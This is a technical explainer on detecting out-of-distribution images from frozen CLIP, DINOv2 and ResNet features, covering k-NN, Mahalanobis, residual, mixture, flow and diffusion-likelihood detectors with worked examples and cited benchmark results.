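# Detecting out-of-distribution images with frozen CLIP, DINOv2 and ResNet features

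## What does it mean to detect unfamiliar images with a frozen encoder?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether an input comes from a different source than the data used to build a machine-learning system. Images from the same source as that data are called in-distribution (ID). For example, a program that sorts photographs of apples by variety will eventually receive a picture of a pear, or one that shows only glare, and it should set that picture aside instead of naming a variety.

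One way to build such a check is to start with a vision encoder, a neural network that turns an image into a fixed-length list of numbers. The list is the image's features, also called its representation or embedding. Someone else has already trained the encoder on a large general collection of images. The builder of the check freezes the encoder, meaning its weights stay unchanged, and checks only whether a new image's features fit those of the ID images. The detector is the rule that turns features into a score and a decision.

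### Why a classifier's confidence is not enough

An ordinary image classifier has no "none of these" option, which limits the use of its probabilities as a simpler check for unfamiliar images. It computes a raw score z for every class and converts the scores with the softmax function, which gives class k the probability exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j). These probabilities always add up to one over the classes in the training data, so the apple classifier divides all the probability among apple varieties even when the image shows a shoe.

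The exponential also turns small leads in raw score into high probabilities. Raw scores of 5, 2 and 1 give the top class a probability of 0.94, and doubling them to 10, 4 and 2 raises it to 0.997. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%.

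Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the structure of ReLU networks causes this overconfidence. A ReLU network, whose units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant, Vx + a, in each. As an input x is multiplied by larger and larger factors, it eventually enters one region and stays there. There, the gaps between the class scores grow in proportion to the factor, so the top softmax probability approaches 1. This happens in almost every direction, under a mild condition on V.

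The proof does not apply directly to images, because it requires inputs that can grow without limit and pixel values are bounded. To measure confidence on images, Hein and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes of animals and vehicles. Its average confidence was 0.95 on new CIFAR-10 pictures and 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes.

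That is lower, though, and the drop is informative. In the noise experiment, too, a genuine digit got even higher confidence than a noise image in about 90% of pairs. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) reports more broadly that softmax confidence performs moderately well at OOD detection despite its poor reputation. Confidence is therefore useful, but it requires a classifier trained on labelled ID images, and labels may not exist. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of tissue slides, which only an expert can annotate, often at too high a cost. A better reason to work with frozen features is that a detector built on them can be label-free, that is, fitted on ID images without their class labels.

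### Encode, fit, threshold

The first of the method's three steps is to run every in-distribution (ID) training image through the encoder and store the features. In *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models* (Bhuyan, 2026), each 224 × 224 colour image has roughly 150,000 pixel values, which the encoders reduce to 512 numbers (CLIP), 768 (DINOv2) or 2,048 (ResNet-50).

Features are smaller than images, but their main advantage is that they give a better measure of similarity. Shifting a photograph of a dog a few pixels sideways changes many pixel values, while photographs of two different animals on the same lawn can have similar pixel values. Ding and colleagues trained a diffusion model, a generative model that can be used to compute how probable an image is, on CIFAR-10 pixels. The model assigned higher probability to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images.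 The separation improved when they trained the same type of model on features from a small network.

The next step is to fit a detector to the ID features alone. A simple detector stores all these features and measures how far a new image's features lie from their k-th nearest neighbour (the k-NN score). Others use the distance from a mean, or a fitted probability density. Fitting a detector takes little computation because the encoder doesn't change. Ding and colleagues trained a diffusion model on ImageNet features in about 12 minutes on one graphics card, and could then score the features of 1,500 images a second.

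The last step is to compare the image's familiarity score, S(x), with a threshold, λ. In *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) classify an image as ID if S(x) ≥ λ and as OOD if S(x) < λ. A distance grows with unfamiliarity, so its sign has to be flipped first. To choose λ, one scores ID images that were not used in the fitting and picks the value that rejects a tolerable share of them. Bhuyan sets that share at 5%, so with 1,000 held-out images the threshold would be just above the 50th lowest score.

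The threshold has to be set on held-out ID images because a detector tends to score its own training images as too familiar. With k-NN, for example, a stored image's nearest neighbour is itself, at distance zero. Setting the threshold this way requires no OOD examples. It fixes the false alarm rate in advance, as long as the ID images keep coming from the same source, but it doesn't determine how many OOD images the detector will miss.

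"Unfamiliar" here means unfamiliar relative to the ID set. If the ID set holds only cars, a bicycle is OOD even if the encoder's training data contained thousands of bicycles. Having useful features for bicycles helps in detecting it.

### New things and new conditions

An image can differ from the ID set in content or appearance, which *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats as two independent axes. Semantic shift is a change in content, as when a driving system trained only on cars and pedestrians encounters a bicycle. Covariate shift is a change in appearance with the classes unchanged, as when the same system, trained on daytime images, has to recognise cars at night. A bicycle at night involves both shifts. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives the usual formal definition of covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs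 changes but the probability of each label given the input stays the same.

OOD images can also be divided into near-OOD images, which closely resemble the ID images and are harder to tell apart from them, and far-OOD images, which clearly differ. For a detector fitted on photographs of dog breeds, a wolf in the snow is near-OOD and a close-up of knitted wool is far-OOD. The benchmark suite *OpenOOD* (2022) separates the two by type of shift. Its near-OOD sets differ from the ID set only in content, while its far-OOD sets also look obviously different.

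Papers differ on which images count as near-OOD. When CIFAR-10 is the ID set, OpenOOD's near-OOD images are photographs of other objects, whereas Bhuyan also counts house numbers and corrupted CIFAR-10 images as near-OOD. Near-OOD averages from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

Researchers also disagree about whether a detector should flag covariate shift. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) adds a "full-spectrum" setting, which tests both detection and robustness to changed conditions. According to *Likelihood-Aware Semantic Alignment for Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), blurred or restyled pictures of known ImageNet classes count as ID in this setting. Bhuyan counts corrupted pictures of known classes as OOD. A detector that flags every blurred photograph would therefore do badly on the first test and well on the second. Such flags are useful if the system relying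 on the detector fails on blurred photographs and a nuisance if it doesn't, so the appropriate test depends on that system.

### The encoders and how they were trained

ResNet-50 is the oldest of the encoders compared here. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) found that adding layers to a plain network could raise even its training error. They added a shortcut that adds the input of a block of layers to its output, so the block only has to supply a correction to that input. They trained such networks, including the 50-layer ResNet-50, to assign 1.28 million labelled photographs to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. For OOD detection, one removes the final classification layer and uses its 2,048 inputs as the image's features.

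CLIP replaces class labels with captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together. For each batch of N pairs, training raises the similarity between each image's features and those of its own caption, and lowers it for the N² − N wrong combinations. Each batch held 32,768 pairs, which gives more than a billion wrong combinations. A label-free detector usually needs only the image encoder.

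Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained DINOv2 without labels or captions. They used self-distillation, in which a "student" network learns to reproduce the output of a "teacher", a copy of itself whose weights are a running average of the student's earlier weights. The two networks receive different crops of the same image, and each turns its crop into a probability distribution over a large set of learned categories. The loss, −Σ p_t log p_s, is small when the student's distribution p_s matches the teacher's p_t. The student also receives images with some patches masked and learns to match the teacher's output at those positions.

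Oquab and colleagues chose DINOv2's 142 million training images from a pool of 1.2 billion web images by picking those that resembled images in curated collections, including ImageNet. ImageNet-like photographs are therefore well within DINOv2's training distribution. The largest model has 1.1 billion parameters, and they distilled the smaller ones from it.

Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, followed DINOv2's recipe at a larger scale, training a model of 6.7 billion parameters on data consisting mainly of 1,689 million images selected from public Instagram posts. During long training, features for the whole image kept improving, but features for individual patches became blurry and less tied to their place in the picture. Their fix, Gram anchoring, keeps the similarities between an image's patches close to those from an earlier stage of training.

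Masked autoencoders (MAE) also learn by predicting hidden patches. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) hid 75% of each ImageNet picture and trained an encoder and a small decoder to fill in the missing pixels, then discarded the decoder. In DINOv2's masked-patch task, the student network instead predicts the teacher network's output for the hidden patches.

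ResNet is an architecture, while CLIP and DINOv2 are training methods. Radford and colleagues used the CLIP method to train five ResNets and three Vision Transformers (ViTs), which cut an image into patches and process them as a sequence. When a paper reports that "CLIP" beat "ResNet", it generally means that a ViT trained on captions beat a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels. The architecture, the training signal and the data all differ, so we can't tell from the result alone which of them mattered. Ding and colleagues help separate these factors by including the same architecture, ViT-B/16, trained with labels, with MAE and with DINO, the forerunner of DINOv2.

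### The test images

Most experiments treat one whole dataset as ID and others as OOD. These experiments are built around either CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, as in Bhuyan's work, or ImageNet-1K, as in the work of Ding and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues.

| Dataset | What it shows | Usual role |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32-pixel photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle | ID |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of the same size in 100 classes | ID, or new classes for CIFAR-10 |
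| SVHN | House numbers photographed from the street | OOD for CIFAR |
| CIFAR-10C | CIFAR-10 pictures with 15 types of corruption, such as blur and noise | Covariate shift for CIFAR-10 |
| CelebA | Faces of celebrities | Far-OOD for CIFAR |
| Textures (DTD) | Close-ups of surfaces and patterns | Far-OOD for CIFAR and ImageNet |
| ImageNet-1K | Photographs from the web in 1,000 classes | ID |
| iNaturalist | Wild species photographed in nature | Far-OOD for ImageNet |
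| ImageNet-O | Objects outside the 1,000 classes, selected because they fooled an ImageNet classifier | Near-OOD for ImageNet |
| NINCO | Objects outside the 1,000 classes, checked by hand | Near-OOD for ImageNet |
| SSB-hard | Classes close in meaning to the 1,000 | Near-OOD for ImageNet |

### Reading the scores

Nearly every result includes two metrics, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID image scores as more familiar than a random OOD image, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. FPR95 is the share of OOD images wrongly accepted as ID when the threshold accepts 95% of ID images. Lower is better.

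An invented example shows how they can differ. Suppose eight ID images have familiarity scores of 20, 19, 17, 16, 14, 13, 12 and 4, and four OOD images have scores of 9, 7, 6 and 2. This gives 8 × 4 = 32 pairs of one ID and one OOD image. The top seven ID images score higher than all four OOD images, which accounts for 28 pairs. The remaining ID image, at 4, scores higher than only one OOD image, the one at 2. The ID image therefore scores higher in 29 of the 32 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.91.

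With only eight ID images, accepting at least 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold has to drop to 4. The detector then accepts the OOD images with scores of 9, 7 and 6 as familiar, missing three of the four OOD images, or 75%. A threshold of 10 would have caught all four but rejected one of the eight ID images.

A single odd ID image causes the whole difference. AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, and this image is misranked in only three of the 32 pairs. But a working detector has to use one threshold, and the image lowers it below the scores of most of the OOD images.

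Real detectors can also combine a high AUROC with a high false positive rate. With CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, Bhuyan reports an AUROC of 0.930 for the k-NN score on CLIP features, but an FPR95 of 0.564, meaning that the detector accepted more than half of the house numbers as ID. Two other detectors in the same comparison, both computed from the outputs of a ResNet-50 classifier, had the same AUROC of 0.916, but one accepted 54% of the house numbers and the other 41%.

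## How is a detector built from the features?

Every detector starts from the features of the ID training images, and some also need the images' class labels. We write the features as z_1, …, z_n, where n is the number of images and each z_i is a list of d numbers.

### Distance to the stored images

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) first divide each list of features by its length, ‖z‖ = √(Σ z_j²), so that only its direction matters. For a new image with features z, they compute the distance ‖z − z_i‖ to the features z_i of every stored image and take the k-th smallest, r_k(z). The familiarity score is −r_k(z).

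With k = 1, a single odd training image can make similar OOD images look familiar. With a larger k, an image looks familiar only if several ID images are nearby, but if k exceeds the number of images in a rare ID class, that class starts to look unfamiliar. Sun and colleagues tried ten values between 1 and 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet. Ding and colleagues, who also used ImageNet as the ID set but with other encoders, found that 50 worked best. They note that choosing k requires a calibration dataset.

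The k-NN score is also a rough density estimate. If k stored images lie within distance r_k of a point, the density there is roughly k / (c · n · r_k^(d−1)), where c is a constant. The exponent is d − 1 because features of length 1 all lie on the surface of a sphere. A smaller distance means a higher density, so a threshold on one is equivalent to a threshold on the other. This holds whatever shape the ID features form.

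A nearest-neighbor detector has to store the training features and search them for each new image. Storing 2,048 features for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, at four bytes per number, takes about 10.5 gigabytes. In the timings by Sun and colleagues, a ResNet-50 classifier alone took 7.04 milliseconds per image, and searching all the stored features raised this to 10.31 milliseconds. When they kept the features from a random 1% of the training images and reduced k to 10, the extra time disappeared and FPR95 hardly changed (54.3% against 54.7%).

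### Distance from a mean

A much smaller detector stores only μ, the average of the ID features. Its score is the cosine similarity z·μ / (‖z‖ ‖μ‖), which is 1 when z points in the same direction as μ. Computing the score takes the same time regardless of the number of ID images. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan et al., 2025) tests such a detector, among others, on street scenes.

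Cosine similarity ignores the fact that ID features vary more in some directions than in others. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account by measuring distance in units of the data's own spread. Its square is

M(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the ID features, a d × d table of how each feature varies by itself and together with every other.

Suppose there are only two features, with mean (0, 0), variances of 4 and 0.25, and no correlation. The squared Mahalanobis distance then reduces to M = x²/4 + y²/0.25. In ordinary distance, the point (3, 0) is farther from the mean than (0, 2), but its M is only 9/4 = 2.25, while that of (0, 2) is 4/0.25 = 16. This is because (3, 0) is 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, which is not unusual, while (0, 2) is 4 standard deviations away, where ID images almost never fall.

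Real features are correlated, so the directions of largest and smallest spread don't line up with individual features. These directions are the eigenvectors of Σ, and the variances along them are its eigenvalues, v_1 to v_d. If a_i is the displacement from the mean along direction i, then M = a_1²/v_1 + … + a_d²/v_d, as in the example. The same displacement therefore adds more to M along a direction with little ID variance.

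The directions in which the features vary least can be the most useful. *Dissecting Mahalanobis* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) computed the Mahalanobis distance from subsets of the directions. For a ViT trained on ImageNet-21K, which has more images and many more classes than ImageNet-1K, FPR95 was lowest when only the half of the directions with the smallest variance was used.

Fitting this detector takes one pass over the features and one matrix inversion. The matrix, Σ, has about 590,000 entries for DINOv2's 768 features and 4.2 million for ResNet-50's 2,048. Sun and colleagues warn that the inversion can be numerically unstable. If the ID images don't outnumber the features, Σ has no inverse, and one has to add a small constant to its diagonal or reduce the number of features first.

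### One mean or one per class

A single mean can be misleading when the ID images form separate groups. Suppose half of them have features near (−5, 0) and the other half near (5, 0). The overall mean is (0, 0), where there are no ID images, yet a new image at that point has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, so the detector classifies it as in-distribution.

With class labels, one can compute a mean μ_c for each class c and use the distance to the nearest one:

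M_class(z) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_w⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

Here Σ_w is the average within-class covariance. All classes share it because most have far too few images to estimate a reliable d × d matrix of their own. ImageNet, for example, has about 1,300 training images per class, while a full covariance matrix for 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries.

A third version, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the global distance from the class distance: M_rel(z) = M_class(z) − M(z). An image that is unusual in a way unrelated to any class is far from both the global mean and the class means, and the subtraction cancels much of that distance. The result depends more on how well the image fits a particular class.

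Subtracting the global distance helps most with encoders that have not been fine-tuned on the ID classes. Janiak and colleagues averaged FPR95 over five OOD datasets, with ImageNet-1K as the ID set. For the ViT trained only on ImageNet-21K, the relative distance lowered FPR95 from 53.2% to 39.8%. For the same type of model fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, it raised FPR95 from 35.7% to 37.6%.

Without labels, only the global version can be used. Janiak and colleagues found that it suits some encoders, such as CLIP, whose OOD features lie far from the ID features regardless of class.

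### Why scaling features to unit length helps

The class version of the Mahalanobis distance works much better with some encoders than with others. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compares two ImageNet classifiers on NINCO, the hand-checked set of objects outside the 1,000 classes. The Swin Transformer, which processes an image in local windows, had higher ImageNet accuracy than the ViT (87.1% against 84.5%), but the detector accepted 58.2% of the OOD images with Swin features and 31.3% with ViT features.

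They traced the difference to the length of the features. The class version treats each class c as a Gaussian with its own mean μ_c and a shared covariance Σ_w. In high dimensions, the features of such a class should have nearly the same length, close to √(tr Σ_w + ‖μ_c‖²), where tr Σ_w is the sum of the variances. The ViT's features behaved roughly this way, but the Swin features varied much more in length, both within and between classes.

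Sharing one variance across classes can make an OOD image look ordinary, as an invented example shows. Suppose the features of class A have an average length of 10, those of class B have an average length of 2, and both spread sideways by about 20% of their length, giving standard deviations of 2 and 0.4. If the classes are equally large, the shared variance is (4 + 0.16)/2 = 2.08. An OOD image 1.5 to the side of class B's mean is almost four of class B's own standard deviations away, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is only 1.5²/2.08, or about 1.1, which is typical of a class B image.

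The fix is to divide each feature vector by its length before computing the means and covariance, and to do the same for each new image. In the example, both classes then have a sideways standard deviation of about 0.2. The OOD image, at 2 along class B's direction and 1.5 to the side, has length 2.5, so scaling moves it to (0.8, 0.6). Its sideways displacement alone then gives a squared distance of 0.6²/0.2² = 9.

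This step lowered the share of accepted NINCO images from 58.2% to 31.3% with the Swin features. Müller and Hein also tested it on 44 ImageNet models and five OOD datasets, and average FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. The unscaled detector often accepted plain black or single-colour images as ID, because they produce weak activations and therefore short features. It did badly on 10 of 17 sets of such synthetic images with the Swin features, and on 14 with those of a fine-tuned CLIP model. After scaling, it passed all 17 with both models.

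The k-NN score also needs features scaled to unit length, but for a slightly different reason. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, ID features were longer than OOD features, so even two similar ID images could be far apart. Scaling lowered FPR95 by 61 percentage points. Müller and Hein found that ID features are not always longer, but scaling removes the problem in either case.

Scaling also discards any information in the features' length. It did not improve detection for three of the 44 models, two of which were ViTs trained with a particular mix of data augmentation and regularization. Müller and Hein showed that the feature lengths of these ViTs were already well behaved. Scaling raised the FPR95 of one of them from 25.7% to 28.3%.

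Janiak and colleagues therefore make the amount of scaling adjustable. They replace z with z/‖z‖^β, which changes its length from ‖z‖ to ‖z‖^(1−β). Setting β = 0 leaves the features unchanged, and β = 1 gives them all length 1. With β = 0.5, lengths of 4 and 16 become 2 and 4, so the features still differ in length, but by less.

| Scaling | Average FPR95, class Mahalanobis |
|---|---|
| None (β = 0) | 41.5% |
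| Unit length (β = 1) | 39.2% |
| β predicted from feature geometry | 37.5% |
| Best β for each model and OOD dataset | 35.8% |

The last row is not achievable in practice, because finding the best β requires the OOD images that the detector is supposed to catch. Janiak and colleagues predicted β from measurements of the ID features, but they trained the prediction rule on other OOD datasets. Their method therefore still needs some OOD data, and it explained only a quarter of the variation in the best β, so scaling features to unit length is the easier default.

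The same study tests whether the geometry of the ID features predicts how well a Mahalanobis detector will work. The best predictor multiplies the local intrinsic dimension (roughly the number of directions in which features vary around a given image) by how steeply the variance within classes declines from the largest direction to the smallest. Across models, this product had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the detector's performance. It could be used to compare encoders without OOD images, but the researchers chose it after examining many other measures, so the correlation may be weaker for new encoders.

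### What lies outside the main directions

ID features usually vary a lot in some directions and very little in the rest. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, use a detector that ignores the former and measures only how far an image strays in the latter. They stack the ID features into a matrix Z with one row per image and compute the eigenvectors of ZᵀZ. The D eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues span the principal subspace. If the columns of R are the remaining d − D eigenvectors, the residual is

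Residual(z) = ‖RRᵀz‖,

the length of the part of z that lies outside the principal subspace.

In the example with variances of 4 and 0.25, the principal subspace with D = 1 is the horizontal axis. The point (3, 0) has a residual of 0 and the point (0, 2) has a residual of 2, so the residual ranks them in the same order as the Mahalanobis distance. The point (100, 0) also has a residual of 0, even though it is 50 standard deviations from the mean. The residual therefore misses any image that is unusual only within the principal subspace.

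It needs no labels and takes one matrix multiplication per image, but the user has to choose D. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 for encoders with more than 1,500 features and 512 for the others. Setting D to 512 leaves 256 directions for an encoder with 768 features but none for a CLIP encoder with 512, so that encoder needs a smaller D. Wang and colleagues suggest a value between a third and two thirds of d.

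The original version of the method also shifts the origin of the feature space to a point computed from a classifier's weights. Ding and colleagues left out this shift because an encoder trained without labels has no such classifier. On a supervised ViT, where they could compare the two versions, omitting the shift lowered the average AUROC only from 0.929 to 0.927.

The residual detects some kinds of OOD image well and others poorly. With ImageNet as the ID set and BiT, a ResNet variant, as the encoder, Wang and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.977 on Textures but only 0.768 on iNaturalist's images of wild species. They attribute the lower score to the residual's lack of information about individual classes, which is needed to tell similar species apart. The iNaturalist images also had the smallest residuals of the four OOD datasets, averaging 4.65 against 8.16 for Textures.

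ViM adds the class information that the residual lacks. Its score is equivalent to α · Residual(z) − ln Σ exp(l_k), where l_k is the classifier's raw score for class k and α puts the residual on the same scale as the largest raw score. Adding this information raised BiT's average AUROC from 0.841 to 0.909, but ViM is not label-free because it requires a classifier for the ID classes.

### Gaussian mixtures and normalizing flows

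The example of the empty overall mean has a label-free solution too. A Gaussian mixture model describes the ID features as K overlapping clusters and finds the clusters by itself. Its density is

p(z) = Σ π_k N(z; μ_k, Σ_k),

where N is the Gaussian density, and each cluster k has its own mean μ_k, covariance Σ_k and share π_k of the data. The familiarity score is log p(z). The class version of the Mahalanobis distance is closely related, with the labelled classes as clusters and one covariance for all of them.

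Keser and colleagues fit the mixture with the expectation-maximization algorithm, which alternates between computing the probability that each image belongs to each cluster and updating the clusters' means, covariances and shares using those probabilities as weights. They choose K with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a good fit to the data and penalizes each additional parameter.

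A Gaussian mixture has many parameters to penalize. With 768 features, each cluster has 768 numbers in its mean and 295,296 distinct numbers in its covariance matrix, so ten clusters have almost three million parameters. Müller and Hein report that attempts to use Gaussian mixtures as add-on detectors at ImageNet scale have not yet succeeded.

Normalizing flows avoid having to choose a number of clusters. A flow is a neural network g that transforms the ID features so that they follow a standard Gaussian distribution, and that one can run backwards without losing information. The density of the original features is

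log p(z) = log N(g(z); 0, I) + log |det J(z)|,

where J(z) is the matrix of derivatives of g at z. The second term corrects for stretching. If a single feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, for instance, g(z) = z/2 makes it standard Gaussian. This squeezes the values into half the space and doubles their density, so one has to multiply the Gaussian density by 1/2 to recover the original.

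Computing the determinant of a large matrix is slow, so Keser and colleagues use RealNVP, a design whose determinant is easy to compute. Each layer splits its input into two parts, x_1 and x_2. It leaves x_1 unchanged and replaces x_2 with x_2 · exp(s(x_1)) + t(x_1), where s and t are small neural networks. The log-determinant is then the sum of the outputs of s. Because x_1 is unchanged, s and t can be recomputed to undo the step. Different layers split the features differently, so every feature gets transformed. Training adjusts s and t to make the ID features as probable as possible.

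### Why likelihood fails on pixels

A flow fitted directly to pixels, without an encoder, can assign higher likelihood to out-of-distribution images than to in-distribution ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10 and computed the likelihood of new images in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a more probable image. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464, while the house numbers of SVHN averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the log-likelihood of the average SVHN image was about 3,300 bits higher than that of the average CIFAR-10 test image.

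Two other kinds of generative model had the same problem, and averaging five separately trained flows didn't help. The flow gave its highest likelihood to images of a single colour, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain this by the variance of the pixels. SVHN and CIFAR-10 images have roughly the same average pixel values, but SVHN's vary less around that average, so SVHN, in their words, "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. Suppose a Gaussian model is fitted to ID data with a mean of 0 and a variance of 4. Its log-density at a value z is a constant minus z²/8. For ID data z² averages 4, so the subtracted term averages 0.5. For OOD data with the same mean but a variance of 0.25, it averages only about 0.03. The model therefore gives the OOD data a higher log-density on average, and this small difference adds up over thousands of pixel values.

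The explanation relies on an approximation around the average image, but it makes correct predictions. It implies that a flow trained on ImageNet, whose pixels vary more than those of the other datasets, should give higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and the flow does. It also implies that making an image greyer should raise its likelihood. When Nalisnick and colleagues did this to CIFAR-10 and SVHN images, the likelihood of both rose.

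Ding and colleagues argue that pixel likelihood depends mostly on background, colour and texture. Features did better in their demonstration with SVHN, but they came from a network trained on the labelled classes of CIFAR-10. Because that network had already learned to separate the ID classes, the demonstration is weak evidence about general-purpose encoders. Features can also fail in a similar way. Unscaled Mahalanobis detectors accept black images, which also have little variation and end up close to the ID data.

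### The likelihood of features under a diffusion model

For their tests on larger datasets, Ding and colleagues again fit a diffusion model, this time to the features of encoders trained by others. Training adds increasing amounts of noise to the ID features, which are unchanged at time t = 0 and almost pure Gaussian noise at t = 1. A neural network s(z, t) learns the gradient of the log-density at each noise level, which points in the direction where the density increases fastest.

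People normally use such a model to generate new data, by starting from noise and removing it step by step. To compute a likelihood, Ding and colleagues instead use the probability flow equation, which moves features along a smooth path without any randomness:

dz/dt = v(z, t) = f(z, t) − ½ g(t)² s(z, t).

The functions f and g are fixed in advance and determine how the noise is added. Starting from an image's features z(0), a numerical solver follows the path to its end point z(1), where the distribution is approximately Gaussian and the density is easy to compute. The likelihood of the features is then

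log p_0(z(0)) = log p_1(z(1)) + ∫ ∇·v(z(t), t) dt,

with the integral running from t = 0 to t = 1.

The integral accounts for the change in volume, as the determinant does in a normalizing flow. The divergence ∇·v is the rate at which neighbouring points move apart. If the points around an image spread over twice the volume, the density at the end is half the density at the start, so the integral adds ln 2.

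Computing the divergence exactly would take a separate derivative for each of the d features, so Ding and colleagues estimate it from a random vector ε as εᵀ(∂v/∂z)ε, which is correct on average. They have to repeat the estimate at every step along the path, so scoring an image takes more computation than a Mahalanobis distance, but the 1,500 images a second mentioned earlier is fast enough for most uses.

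The detector has no k, D or K to choose, but its network has settings such as the number of layers and the learning rate. Ding and colleagues used the same settings for all encoders. When they varied these settings at random on DINOv2 features, the models that gave higher likelihood to held-out ID images also detected OOD images better. If this holds for other encoders, one can tune the detector with ID images alone by choosing the settings that give the highest likelihood, whereas the k-NN score has no likelihood by which to choose k.

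With labels, one can also train the diffusion model to give a separate density for each class, then score a new image under the class that a classifier predicts. On a supervised ViT, this version had an average AUROC of 0.964, about the same as ViM's 0.962.

### The best detector depends on the encoder

Ding and colleagues compared three label-free detectors on six encoders trained with class labels. They used ImageNet as the ID set and averaged AUROC over Textures, iNaturalist, ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O. OpenImage-O contains 17,632 varied photographs that Wang and colleagues checked by hand for objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Ding and colleagues computed the residual without shifting the origin.

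| Encoder | Number of features | k-NN | Residual | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 768 | 0.925 | 0.927 | **0.952** |
| DeiT | 768 | **0.855** | 0.842 | 0.829 |
| Swin | 1,024 | 0.922 | **0.928** | 0.916 |
| BiT | 2,048 | **0.852** | 0.841 | 0.817 |
| ResNet50d | 2,048 | **0.897** | 0.867 | 0.832 |
| RepVGG | 2,560 | **0.878** | 0.840 | 0.820 |

On the ViT, the diffusion model is clearly the best. It also has the lowest FPR95, 22.8% against 39.2% for k-NN. It comes last on the other five encoders, and on ResNet50d, a modified ResNet-50, it trails k-NN by 0.065.

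Ding and colleagues mention two properties of convolutional networks such as ResNet50d, BiT and RepVGG that might explain this. These networks' features have more dimensions, so modeling their density accurately may require a larger network than the one used. The features also come out of a ReLU, so they have no negative values.

This explanation is untested, as none of the experiments changed the number of dimensions or removed the ReLU while keeping the rest the same. It also can't fully explain the results, because the diffusion model comes last with DeiT's features too, and DeiT has the same architecture and number of features as the ViT but differs in how it was trained. It would be useful to compress ResNet50d's features to 768 dimensions and fit the diffusion model again.

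Keser and colleagues found a similar pattern with other detectors. Their ID images were German street scenes from Cityscapes, and their OOD images came from Lost and Found, which shows similar streets with unexpected obstacles on the road. The table gives FPR95, so lower is better. Average similarity is the mean cosine similarity to all ID training images. Grounding DINO is a model that finds objects described in text, but they used only its image encoder.

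| Encoder | Average similarity | Gaussian mixture | Normalizing flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (RN50x64) | 24% | **23%** | 37% |
| DINOv2 (ViT-G/14) | **30%** | 39% | 46% |
| Grounding DINO (Swin-B) | 47% | 32% | **16%** |

Grounding DINO ranks last of the three encoders when the detector is average similarity, but by far the best when it is a normalizing flow. Comparing encoders with a single detector can therefore partly reflect how well that detector suits each encoder.

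Studies disagree on whether k-NN or the Mahalanobis distance works better. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Sun and colleagues found that k-NN did better, with an average FPR95 of 54.7% against 87.4% for the class version of the Mahalanobis distance. Müller and Hein found that Mahalanobis did better on average over their 44 models, with 42.5% against 48.9% for k-NN, even before scaling the features to unit length. The two studies used different OOD datasets and differently trained networks, so neither result shows which detector is better in general.

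If labels are available, the Mahalanobis distance on unit-length features is a sensible first choice. Of the detectors Müller and Hein compared, it had the lowest average FPR95 and was the best for 30 of the 44 models. However, those models were all classifiers trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, which was also the ID set. Label-free detection has no comparable favourite, but k-NN is a reasonable start because it assumes little about the features. Ding and colleagues found that, for encoders trained without labels, the choice of detector mattered less than the choice of encoder.

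## What do CLIP, DINOv2 and ResNet features keep and discard?

A detector uses only an image's features, so two images with identical features get the same score, however different they look. Which images have similar features depends largely on the encoder's training task. Training makes the features more sensitive to differences that help with the task and less sensitive to those that make it harder. It neither rewards nor penalizes other differences, so the features may or may not keep them.

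### What each kind of training rewards

Training on class labels, as with ResNet-50, favours any feature that separates the classes. Stripes distinguish a zebra from other animals, so the features should keep information about stripes. Colour doesn't help to identify a car, but the features may still keep it because the final classification layer can ignore it.

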